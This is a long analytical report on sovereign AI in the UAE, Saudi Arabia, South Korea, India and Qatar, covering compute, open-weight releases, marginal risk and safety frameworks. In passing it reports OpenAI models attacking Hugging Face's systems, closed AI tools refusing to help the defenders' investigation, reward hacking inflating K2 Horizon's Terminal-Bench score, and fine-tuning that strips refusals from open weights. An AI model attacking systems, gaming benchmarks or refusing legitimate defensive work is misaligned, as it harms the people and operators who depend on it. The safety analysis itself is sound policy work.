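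Unequal access to the best models could widen the gap. Suppose a developer is eight months behind the leader. The leader now works twice as fast with its best unreleased model, while the follower works one and a half times as fast with a public one. After a year, the leader has made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old speed, and the follower 18, so the gap has grown from eight months of work at that speed to 14.

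This has not yet happened to the best open-weight developers, whose distance from the closed frontier hardly changed between June and December 2026. But that comparison covers only released models, and the leading companies may be further ahead with their unreleased ones.

AI will probably help Gulf developers build better models with fewer experienced people. It is less likely to help them catch up while Anthropic and OpenAI have better models for their own research and can refuse to let other developers use them for theirs. A Gulf developer could use an open-weight model for research without permission, but that model would be months behind the best ones.

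### What each route needs to get near the frontier

To finish within about three months of the best closed models, a developer would need different things on each route:

- **Published recipes** would have to include the leading companies' current methods, and the developer would need enough chips to test them at full size. Neither is true now.
- **Continued training** works if Moonshot or another company keeps publishing weights that are about three months old in frontier terms. The developer must also switch quickly to each new base without damaging its skills.
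- **Distillation** needs a teacher close to the frontier and permission to learn from it. Open-weight teachers meet the second condition but leave the student further behind.
- **Reinforcement learning** needs a strong base, several months on most of the 35,000 chips, and far more gradable tasks than public collections contain. Success is most likely in programming, mathematics and office software.
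- **A new team** needs a core of people who have trained frontier models, authority to choose the methods, and probably several times the 2025 chip authorisation.
- **Shares** would need a separate licence for the weights and methods, and the American government would have to tolerate it.

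## How South Korea, India and Qatar compare

South Korea's best language model in August 2026, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, and Abu Dhabi's K2 Horizon matched that score three weeks later. Korean developers' training runs are also about the same size, without access to a campus like Stargate UAE. India and Qatar are further behind. Korea's chip plans are similar in scale to those of the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and Qatar has a similar form of government, but only the UAE and Saudi Arabia have both.

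### What the CNAS index counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) lists state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. To be included, a project needs a formal government document, such as a contract or a law, and a real contribution of money, land or computing power. Investment by a sovereign wealth fund counts, so a company like Humain can qualify. If the budget is public, the state must have put in at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model.

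Those minimums are low, so the number of projects in a country is a poor guide to its spending. India has the most projects (11), but the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. The investment figures also combine announced plans with money that governments have already spent.

The table compares the April version, which one of its creators described in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, with the August version.

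| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Projects | 139 | 184 |
| Model projects | 50 | About 63 |
| Built from scratch | 17, plus 4 that also used an existing model | 21 |
| Projects with a known base model | 23 | 25 |
| Uses of Meta's Llama as a base | 14 | 14 |

The number of from-scratch projects has more than doubled since the end of 2024. By these figures, they make up a third of all model projects. CNAS puts the share at about 40%, perhaps because it includes projects that do both.

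Llama is still the most popular base, but the number of projects using it did not rise between the two versions. Only one project used Alibaba's Qwen models before 2025, but four more did that year, one in each quarter, including Abu Dhabi's K2 Think. Consensus Drift lists Saudi Arabia's ALLaM as a Llama-based project, although its developers trained one version from scratch, so a single label may not fit every model in a family.

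A "sovereign" project can also depend heavily on foreign companies. The index includes a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. A government department sponsors it and G42's cloud company provides infrastructure, but the American company Oracle operates it. Even this fairly small cluster has about eight times as many chips as SK Telecom, a Korean telephone company, planned to use to pre-train its largest model.

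### South Korea's national tournament

In June 2025 the Korean government announced a competition to develop a national AI model. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe how it works. Fifteen groups of companies applied and the government chose five. It gives them chips, data and money for researchers, tests their models about every six months and eliminates the weakest. The total budget is about $350 million.

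In the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100s for the three teams that needed them. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit people from abroad, but only the start-up Upstage took the money. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had trained language models before ChatGPT came out, so Korea began with more local experience than the Gulf.

The competition's independence rule lets teams copy a foreign model's design but requires them to train all the parameters themselves. The government disqualified Naver in January 2026 because its model used parts of Qwen to process images and sound. K2 Think and humain-m3 would also have failed, since each started from a complete Chinese model. But the rule doesn't remove every foreign influence. SK Telecom generated some of its training text with other developers' open models, as the Institute of Foundation Models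 did for K2 Horizon.

Motif Technologies, a start-up founded in 2025, took the vacant place. Kim (2026) reported that its Motif 3 scored 47 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, ahead of Upstage's Solar Open 2 (37), SK Telecom's A.X K2 (35) and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 (31). Five days later the government eliminated Motif and kept the other three. According to Lee (2026), the science ministry found Motif's model less useful in practice than the others.

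This was possible because the Intelligence Index counted for 25 of the 100 points, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the Index was therefore worth only about four points. Experts and users decided another 60 points. This scoring is reasonable for choosing a model for Korean offices, but it is poorly suited to finding the team most likely to reach the frontier.

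### How SK Telecom trained A.X K2

A.X K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active. SK Telecom pre-trained it from scratch on about 8.2 trillion tokens:

6 × 33 billion × 8.2 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is slightly less than the largest K2 Horizon model took and about a third of K2-V2's total. Upstage used even less compute for Solar Open 2, which still scored two points more than A.X K2. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model has 15 billion active parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, which implies about 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

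SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company planned for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Each B200 can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit format that SK Telecom used:

1.6 × 10²⁴ / (512 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 6.05 million seconds) ≈ 12% utilisation

The 70 days may include interruptions, so utilization may have been above 12% while the chips were running. But 12% is much lower than the 35% assumed earlier for the Gulf. At 12%, 35,000 GB300s would deliver about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days of 8-bit training, a third of the earlier estimate.

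The model is strong at mathematics but has clear weaknesses. In the comparison on SK Telecom's *A.X K2* page, it beat seven other open-weight models on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition with 97.1%. It scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 8.3% for its predecessor but below K2 Horizon's 32.0%, and had the lowest score on a web-search test. Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2* page gives the model an Intelligence Index score of 9. That score is probably from a later, harder version of the index, so it is not evidence of a decline since August.

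South Korea, like the Gulf, has chips that its best model builders can't use. SK Telecom collected 16.2 trillion tokens but used only half of them, because it lacked the computing power and time for the rest. Yet in September 2026 only 51.8% of the government's own 10,104 Nvidia chips were in use, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. The government had divided the chips among 215 projects.

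### A Korean frontier project, and the law that would cover it

The Korean government now wants to give a single project far more chips. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) from 2027 in a model that can compete with the best Chinese open-weight models, as Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Most of the money is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won is for training data. Participating companies must match the state's investment. The teams in the tournament had told the ministry that they could not compete at the frontier without such a project.

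A Vera Rubin chip can do 35 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, according to *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026). If that figure is for 4-bit numbers, 10,000 of these chips have the computing power of about 23,000 GB300s, or two-thirds of G42's 2025 authorisation. Korea would then have a cluster similar in size to the Gulf companies', with a clear commitment to use it for training.

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet other conditions. Developers of such models must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. These duties do not cover A.X K2, which was trained with about a sixtieth of that compute. The planned cluster could reach the threshold in two or three months. The maximum fine is only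 30 million won (about $22,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

The country also has an AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024 to test models and do research but cannot block a release. The national competition provides another check, because one of its benchmarks, worth 15 of the 100 points, covers safety, reliability and five other subjects. If the subjects count equally, safety and reliability together are worth about four points.

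Naver and Samsung signed the Seoul commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made at a summit there in May 2024. The three companies leading the remaining teams, SK Telecom, LG and Upstage, did not. Their ownership is more ordinary than in the Gulf. SK Telecom is a listed company, LG AI Research belongs to the LG group and Upstage is a private start-up.

### India's start-ups and subsidised chips

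The Indian government supports many developers. It approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission pays part of the price when approved users rent chips from private cloud companies. By late 2025 it covered about 38,000 chips of several kinds. That is slightly more than the United States had authorised for G42, but start-ups, universities and public bodies share the Indian chips.

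Sarvam, a private start-up in Bengaluru with venture-capital investors, received one of the largest allocations, 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. Its 2025 model Sarvam-M adapted one of Mistral's. In February 2026, at an AI summit in Delhi, Sarvam presented two models that it had trained from scratch. The larger has 105 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, and trained on about 12 trillion tokens:

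6 × 10 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

At 35% utilisation, 4,096 H100s could do that in about six days. Even at a third of that utilisation they would need less than three weeks, so a lack of chips doesn't explain why Sarvam's model isn't larger. The summit also featured Param2, from a publicly funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. CNAS puts India among the few countries with working programmes for computing power, models and data.

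No Indian developer signed the Seoul commitments. The government's November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of an AI law. The safety institute India announced in January 2025 is a network for research and testing and has no regulatory powers.

### Qatar's Fanar and its state AI company

Qatar is politically the closest of the three to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It is a Gulf monarchy with a large sovereign wealth fund, and state-backed organisations run its main AI projects.

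The Qatar Computing Research Institute develops the Arabic model Fanar. The institute is part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, which belongs to the state-backed Qatar Foundation. For the first version, in late 2024, it trained one model with 7 billion parameters from scratch and adapted another, with 9 billion, from Google's Gemma 2. The main model in Fanar 2.0, from 2026, has 27 billion parameters. The institute made it by training Google's Gemma 3 on about 120 billion more tokens:

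6 × 27 billion × 120 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²² FLOP

Fanar's training used about an eightieth of the compute that went into pre-training A.X K2, not counting what Google used to train the base model. The institute had 256 H100s, equivalent to about 100 of the GB300s that G42 can buy. Fanar's developers want it to handle Arabic well, including dialects, and a 27-billion-parameter model is a sensible choice for that.

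Qatar's sovereign wealth fund launched a separate AI company, Qai, in December 2025. Qai and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion partnership for AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. Like Humain's data-centre business, the partnership could bring many chips into the country without giving local researchers access to them.

No Qatari developer signed the Seoul commitments. In early 2026 Qatar had official guidelines on the use of AI but no general AI law or AI safety institute.

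### Chips, government or both?

| Country | Compute for local developers | Talent | Best model known | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | At least 35,000 GB300s authorised for G42; share for training unknown | Experienced team, partly in California and France | K2 Horizon: 47 on Index 4.1.1 | Members of the ruling family chair G42 and the council above TII |
| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 GB300s authorised for Humain; share for training unknown | Some experience from ALLaM; MiniMax built the largest model | humain-m3: strong in Arabic, Chinese base | Prime minister chairs the fund that controls Humain |
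| South Korea | 10,104 government chips, plus companies' own; 10,000 Vera Rubins planned for one project | Several teams that train from scratch | Motif 3: 47 on Index 4.1.1 | AI law with a high threshold; safety institute |
| India | About 38,000 subsidised chips, shared widely | Start-ups and universities that train from scratch | Sarvam 105B: far behind the frontier | Existing laws and guidelines; safety institute |
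| Qatar | 256 H100s for Fanar | Small research institute | Fanar 27B: Arabic, Google base | Guidelines; state-backed developer |

Like the Gulf, South Korea has big chip plans. In November 2026, Nvidia reaffirmed a plan to supply 260,000 chips for public and private projects there, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea’s Bae Says Nvidia Reaffirmed 260,000-GPU Plan* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *South Korea AI investment* that Korea's investment plans also include 18.4 gigawatts of data centres, more than three times the capacity of the planned UAE–US campus. Korea makes much of the memory that Nvidia's chips need, which gives it some bargaining power that the Gulf lacks. So far, though, Korean and Emirati developers have trained their models with similar amounts of compute.

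The state also controls AI development in Qatar, so this isn't unique to the two countries. But a mistake by the team behind Fanar, Qatar's language model, would have limited consequences, because the team's 256 chips are far too few to train a frontier model.

In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, a few people could assign tens of thousands of chips to one training run without a parliamentary vote or a public competition. The Korean government has to put its frontier project in the national budget, invite applications and find companies willing to pay half. Outsiders therefore know the planned number of chips, the cost and the goal before training begins. When the ministry eliminated Motif, it had to explain the scores in public within two days. This openness lets critics examine the plan while it can still be changed, though it doesn't make a model safe.

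Korea's advantage could shrink because the state would own part of the company that builds the frontier model. The science ministry runs the project and also enforces the AI Basic Act, so it would have to decide whether to enforce safety rules against its own investment. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh already have this conflict of interest.

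## Publishing the weights: Gulf practice and its effects at frontier scale

All three Abu Dhabi developers have published the weights of large models. Humain offers a small model for download and has promised a large one. These releases add little risk because anyone can already download stronger Chinese models. That would change if a Gulf developer published a model less than about three months behind the best closed ones, and it could change sooner for a particular skill such as hacking. None of the four developers appears to have said publicly how dangerous a model would have to be for them to withhold its weights.

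### What each developer releases, and on what terms

| Model | What outsiders get | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B (TII, May 2023) | Weights | A royalty at first, then Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon 180B (TII, September 2023) | Weights | List of forbidden uses; hosting services need TII's permission |
| Falcon 2 and later (TII, from May 2024) | Weights | Licence based on Apache 2.0, with a list of forbidden uses |
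| Jais, first version (G42, August 2023) | Weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Seraj (Inception42, 2026) | Access through G42's Compass platform | Closed |
| K2 Horizon (Institute of Foundation Models, September 2026) | Weights, code, training records, and data or recipes | Apache 2.0 for models and code |
| ALLaM 7B preview (February 2025) | Weights | Research licence |
| ALLaM 34B (Humain, August 2025) | Humain Chat | Closed |
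| humain-m3 (Humain, September 2026) | Preview through Humain Node | MiniMax Community License planned for the weights |

TII's first licence for Falcon 40B required companies that earned more than $1 million a year from the model to pay TII 10% of the excess. Within days TII switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying TII. It was stricter with Falcon 180B, which cloud companies could not offer as a shared service without its permission. The licences for its later models are permissive again but forbid certain uses, such as breaking the law. TII can enforce these restrictions against identifiable companies, but they are little use against criminals.

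K2 Horizon has the most generous terms in the Gulf. MBZUAI announced on 3 September 2026 that all six models were fully open, but IFM was still publishing some of the material. The model card for the 7-billion-parameter version, IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, lists the training data, recipe and code as public. For the flagship, IFM had released only the final weights and promised to release the data, training code and intermediate versions later. The 32-billion-parameter model came out before its training was complete, according to IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B FP8*. Where IFM has no right to redistribute a dataset, it describes how it built the data.

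Humain publishes much less. LM Market Cap, a site that tracks language models, lists a 7-billion-parameter preview as the most open version of ALLaM. A 70-billion-parameter version appears in a research paper, but its developers had not published the weights by April 2026.

The planned licence for humain-m3 could cause problems for Humain's customers. According to SemiAnalysis, MiniMax's licence requires attribution and notice, and users with more than $20 million in revenue also need written authorisation. Most large Saudi companies earn far more than that. Unless Humain has negotiated an exception, a bank in Riyadh might need permission from MiniMax, in Shanghai, to run humain-m3 on its own servers. On MiniMax-M3's Hugging Face page, one user complained that the licence's definition of commercial use conflicts with its examples, although others praised the terms as an improvement on MiniMax's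 previous licence.

### Why they publish

The Institute gives scientific and national reasons for publishing its weights. Xing said in the launch announcement that the most important technology of the time "should be built with the world, not kept from it". His colleague Hector Liu said that developers could verify every claim the Institute makes. Humain wants researchers and companies to build Arabic products on humain-m3, according to its announcement in GDN Online. Mistral and Humain emphasised control in their joint announcement, since a customer that holds the weights can adapt a model and choose where to run it.

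G42 has supported open frontier models, at least in principle. On 27 July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group Nvidia formed to promote open models and tools for cybersecurity. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "an essential part of that future, alongside frontier closed models" (The National, 2026), and added that developers should design in security from the start. He did not promise that G42 would publish a frontier model, and the main new product that year from G42's model company, Seraj, is closed.

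The alliance grew out of an incident earlier that month, in which several OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed AI tools, but the tools blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* uses this case to argue that regulators should treat open models as defensive assets. It concedes that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, but says closed models carry similar risks.

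The membership partly follows commercial interests. The Next Web noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not founding members, and neither was Z.ai, the Chinese company that made GLM-5.2. Nvidia's list has since grown to more than 100 organisations. It includes G42 but not TII, MBZUAI or Humain, although Humain's partners Cohere, Mistral, Reflection AI and SpaceXAI are on it.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. This fits G42. It rents out data centres and cloud services, and a customer who downloads a free model still needs chips to run it. It also has little income from selling access to its own models, so it would lose little by giving them away.

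Openness is also a way for the Institute to stand out. Few people would choose K2 Horizon over a stronger Chinese model for its scores, but the Chinese companies don't publish their training data. Openness can also help a young laboratory recruit researchers who want to publish their work. These reasons would weaken if the Institute reached the frontier, because it could then charge for access and its methods would be worth hiding.

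### What changes once the weights are public

A closed model runs on its owner's computers, so the owner can cut people off. When the American government objected to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended it worldwide. Nobody could do that with K2 Horizon, because even if the Institute deleted its files from Hugging Face, every existing copy would still work. An open model can also have an enormous number of copies. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, said that people had downloaded the open weights of its H3 model more than 200 million times in four months, according to National Business Daily (2026).

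The owner of a closed model can also watch how people use it, which is how Anthropic noticed the fraudulent accounts that it linked to MiniMax and others. A developer that publishes weights can do this only when people use the model through its own service. The Institute's instructions for the K2 Horizon flagship call for one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A small company can rent such a server and run the model without anyone outside the company seeing the questions or answers.

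The safeguards are also easier to remove, because post-training leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the parameters. Training a model further until it stops refusing usually takes far less computing power than the original training. Full openness can make removal easier still if it includes intermediate versions from before post-training, which have no learned refusals to remove.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, with mixed results. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two defences whose inventors had reported strong resistance, and found that small changes to the attacker's training method defeated them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, also concluded that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight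 models.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered material relevant to biological weapons. This protection withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering would probably protect less against hacking, because attackers and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge.

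The Institute can use this method because it chooses its own pre-training data, although it would also have to filter the synthetic text it gets from other models. Humain could not use it for humain-m3, because MiniMax had already trained the base. The safety training that Humain promised before publishing the weights should reduce careless and casual misuse, but it is unlikely to stop a determined group with some technical skill.

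### When a Gulf release would start to add risk

Publishing the weights of a dangerous model may not increase overall danger if people can already download an equally capable one. Researchers call the added risk from a release its *marginal risk*. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for assessing releases this way in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and counted existing technology such as search engines as part of the baseline.

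By this standard, K2 Horizon added very little. The flagship's model card compares it with four open-weight rivals on 18 benchmarks, and it leads on two, one for using software tools and one for answering questions about code. Nor would a criminal save money by using it, because the smaller Qwen 3.8 27B outscored it and can run on a single data-centre chip.

The general abilities of humain-m3 would add little too, since MiniMax has already published the base model and a newer one of the same size. Yan has since called M3 itself "very poor". Arabic may be an exception. The extra training seems to have improved the model's Arabic, so the published weights might help people write more convincing scams or propaganda in the language. The right comparison for that risk is the public model with the best Arabic, which may not be the best overall.

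A stronger Gulf model would add risk from the point at which it overtook the best public weights. The size of the effect depends partly on how much earlier the public gets a given level of ability:

months brought forward = lag of the best public weights − lag of the Gulf model

Both lags are measured from the best closed model, and a negative result means the release doesn't make capabilities public any sooner. The best public weights are about three months behind in general ability (December 2026) and six to seven months behind in hacking (October 2026). The table uses the same assumed lag for a Gulf model in both areas.

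| Gulf model's lag | Brought forward in general ability | Brought forward in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 9–11 months (K2 Horizon in December 2026) | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 months | Nothing | Up to 1 month |
| 3 months | Nothing | 3–4 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 5–6 months |
| None | 3 months | 6–7 months |

Publishing weights a few months earlier can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. When a closed model becomes able to find a new class of software flaws, its owner can give defenders access first. They then have until similar weights become public to fix the flaws. A Gulf release that halved that time would leave more systems open to attack, even if a Chinese company would have published an equally capable model later.

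If a Gulf developer downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and spent several months training it in programming with reinforcement learning, the resulting model could surpass every public model at programming, and perhaps at hacking, while its general score hardly changed. This would add risk without producing a frontier model. Developers should therefore test each dangerous skill separately and not rely on an overall index.

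Publishing the methods along with the weights could have a longer effect, because it helps other people build the next model as well as use the current one. At K2 Horizon's level, many of the methods were already in the research literature. At the frontier, they would include some that the leading companies keep secret, and developers in any country could use them.

There are two serious objections to relying on marginal risk. One is that small steps add up. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model two points better than the last. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the level of public models by 20 points, and perhaps nobody has judged whether that level is safe. A limit on the absolute level of danger would catch this cumulative increase, which a comparison with the previous release would miss.

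The baseline also depends on companies in China. Moonshot or MiniMax could stop publishing weights, whether for profit or because Beijing told them to, and American regulators were rumoured in July to be considering bans on certain open models. The best public model would then stay at the same level while Gulf developers improved, and a release that would have been harmless one year could be the most dangerous available the next. The baseline is still rising. MiniMax has introduced M4, a 2.74-trillion-parameter model that Yan placed among the best open Chinese models. M4 is so large that it needs several servers. A Gulf model with the same abilities that ran on one server would make those abilities available to more people.

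OpenAI has shown how a developer can test a model's risks before publishing its weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its open-weight GPT-OSS models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with its closed model o3 and with other companies' open-weight models. The altered models were weaker than o3 and only slightly better at biology than the existing open ones, which helped OpenAI decide to publish. The test cannot prove that nobody will find a better way to train the models, but it is much more informative than checking whether the original versions refuse harmful requests. No Gulf developer appears to have published a similar test.

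### Benefits at today's level and at the frontier

The benefits of publishing Gulf weights also depend on what other open models already offer. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to investigate its attackers, so a weaker Gulf model would have added little. A hospital or ministry that wants to keep its data on its own computers can already choose among several good Chinese and American models. Gulf weights add most in Arabic and as an alternative to Chinese and American models, which may matter to some governments.

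Openness about training has been more useful, because few developers offer it. The researchers at ETH Zurich could inspect K2 Think's training data, so they were able to show that it included some of the model's test problems. MBZUAI said that the Institute had removed material overlapping with the main benchmarks from the training data for K2 Think V2. The Institute has also become more willing to correct itself. For example, it disclosed that reward hacking had inflated K2 Horizon's Terminal-Bench score.

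The same material is valuable for safety research. Researchers can use a model's training data and intermediate versions to look for the text from which it learned a dangerous skill, and to see roughly when the skill appeared. Outsiders could also confirm that a developer had filtered its data as promised. With a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, outsiders can test the finished weights but can't do any of this.

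Publishing the weights of a frontier model would bring larger benefits and larger risks than publishing those of a less capable one. Defenders would get better tools without needing an American company's permission, and independent researchers could study the most capable kind of model directly. A Gulf developer could provide some of these benefits with less risk by first giving selected hospitals, security teams and universities access under contract, and publishing the weights later.

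### Could full openness replace an outside audit?

In some respects, a fully open model is easier to audit than a closed one. Anyone with enough chips can run any test on K2 Horizon, including training it to be as dangerous as possible, and the Institute can't choose who tests it or block the results. An outside evaluator of a closed model normally has to ask the developer for access and may have to accept limits on what it can publish.

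The main weakness is that outsiders get the weights only when everyone else does, so if they find something dangerous, it is too late to withdraw the model. The Institute's technical report on K2 Horizon came out in November, two months after the weights. To prevent harm, an auditor needs the model before publication, enough time to test it, and some power to delay the release.

Checking an open model also depends on volunteers. Nobody has a duty to search the 15.1 trillion tokens that the K2 Horizon flagship trained on, or to pay for tests in biology and hacking. ETH Zurich's researchers examined K2 Think because of a striking claim about it, and a less famous model might get no serious examination.

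Outsiders also can't tell from the weights or the data whether a developer has a stronger model that it uses privately, how well it protects that model from theft, or whether managers overruled their own safety staff. These questions would matter most if Abu Dhabi or Riyadh built a frontier model and decided not to publish it. An outside audit would have to cover the organisation as well as the model.

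### Would any of them withhold the weights?

G42 comes closest to having a condition for publishing weights. Its safety framework calls for stronger protection of a model's weights as its dangerous capabilities grow, and G42 can't protect weights it has published. This implies that G42 should keep a sufficiently dangerous model private. But the framework doesn't bind TII or the Institute, whose Falcon and K2 models are the main ones Abu Dhabi publishes.

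Humain has promised to finish safety training before it publishes humain-m3, but the promise leaves Humain free to decide when that training is good enough. The Institute and TII do not appear to have published any condition under which they would hold back weights for safety reasons. The Institute would find it hardest to add such a condition later, because openness is the main promise it makes about its models. Adding one now would be easier, because every model the Institute can build is well below the best public ones and the condition would not stop any release.

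## What the developers have promised on safety

G42 is the only one of the four Gulf developers known to have published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if they appear. An outside organisation ranked G42's February 2025 framework third of 12, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but had helped G42 write it. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) promised a framework in May 2024 and missed the deadline. Humain and the Institute of Foundation Models never promised one, so the developer of the Gulf's strongest model, K2 Horizon, has no public commitment of this kind.

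### The Seoul commitments

G42 and TII were among the first 16 companies to sign the voluntary Seoul commitments in May 2024. The strictest commitment is not to develop or deploy a model if they can't sufficiently reduce its risks. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, stressed in its press release that companies from China and the UAE had joined in this promise.

The text, which appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight commitments:

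1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and check how close a model is to them.
3. Explain how the company will keep risks below the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased weights.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model at all.
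5. Keep investing in the ability to do all this.
6. Give people inside the company clear responsibility for it, with enough resources.
7. Report publicly on progress, except where this would increase risk or reveal very sensitive commercial information.
8. Explain how governments, researchers and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's compliance.

The companies promised to show how they had met these commitments by publishing a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised internal and external *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

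The promises apply only to frontier models, defined in the text as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. No Gulf model has met that definition, so G42 and TII could keep their promises about testing and deployment without testing anything. Models that fall short of it can still be dangerous, because the definition gets harder to meet as the most advanced models improve, but making a biological weapon doesn't get any harder.

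Another weakness is the role of a company's "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Companies are supposed to consult it on their thresholds where appropriate and to share details with it that they can't publish. A government with no stake in the company could use this information to check the company's decisions. But in Abu Dhabi, G42's chairman has also been the national security adviser, and TII is part of the government, so both developers could share everything they are supposed to without anyone independent seeing it.

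### Who published a framework

| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| TII | May 2024 | None known |
| Institute of Foundation Models | No | None known |
| Humain | No | None known |
| MiniMax, which built humain-m3 | February 2025 | None known |

Four more companies, including MiniMax, joined shortly before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20. Twelve of them had published frameworks by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). IBM and Samsung had published something similar, according to an earlier edition. The remaining six were TII, MiniMax, Mistral, Inflection AI and the Chinese companies 01.AI and Zhipu AI, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

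G42, Cohere and the Korean company Naver all published frameworks, though none of them was at the frontier. TII could argue that it did not need to publish one because it had no frontier model and had turned to small ones, but it had signed knowing that its models were behind the best American ones. If it thought the promise did not apply to small models, it could have published a page saying so and stating what size or ability would make the promise apply.

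Humain and the Institute of Foundation Models did not exist at the time of the Seoul summit. Other companies joined its safety commitments in February 2025, so signing late was possible. Either developer could also publish a safety framework without signing anything.

Among Humain's partners, Cohere and xAI have safety frameworks, but MiniMax and Mistral had not published theirs when Stelling and colleagues checked. The difference matters most for humain-m3, because MiniMax has not fulfilled its safety promise and Humain has made none.

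### What G42's framework requires

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. G42 had help from METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies risk management in AI companies.

The framework covers two hazards, biological weapons and cyberattacks. G42 must act if a model could enable someone with only introductory experience in biology to develop a biological weapon, or could help design a much more damaging kind. The cyber hazard is a model that automates powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage. On its website, G42 also lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible future additions.

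These are *capability thresholds*, the levels of a dangerous capability at which G42 must use stronger safeguards. They are hard to apply because G42 has set no test score at which a model counts as able to help a beginner make a weapon, and because "critical damage" could mean a hospital offline for a day or a national power cut.

G42 has promised to test its models throughout their development and use. It starts with standard benchmarks related to each hazard. If its model scores lower than another company's model that evaluators have found to be clearly below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own is too. Otherwise it must test the model in more depth. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by training it further or giving it tools.

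The presumption saves a small developer a lot of work, and it was reasonable when G42's models were far weaker than those already tested elsewhere. It would be less useful for a model like K2 Horizon, which scored 87.3% on the science test GPQA Diamond. In August 2025, OpenAI judged that its open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, which scored about 80%, was below the company's biological threshold. Claude Opus 4 also scored about 80%, but Anthropic released it in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

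GPQA Diamond is only a rough guide to this kind of danger, since answering exam questions is different from guiding someone through laboratory work. But the scores suggest that if G42's rule applied to K2 Horizon, comparing it with these older models would not be enough to clear it. G42 would have to compare it with a stronger model that someone had shown to be safe, or do the in-depth tests.

The results determine which safeguards a model needs. G42 has four levels for deployment and four for security.

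| Level | Safeguards when people use the model | Protection of the weights and data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant security risk; G42 may publish the weights |
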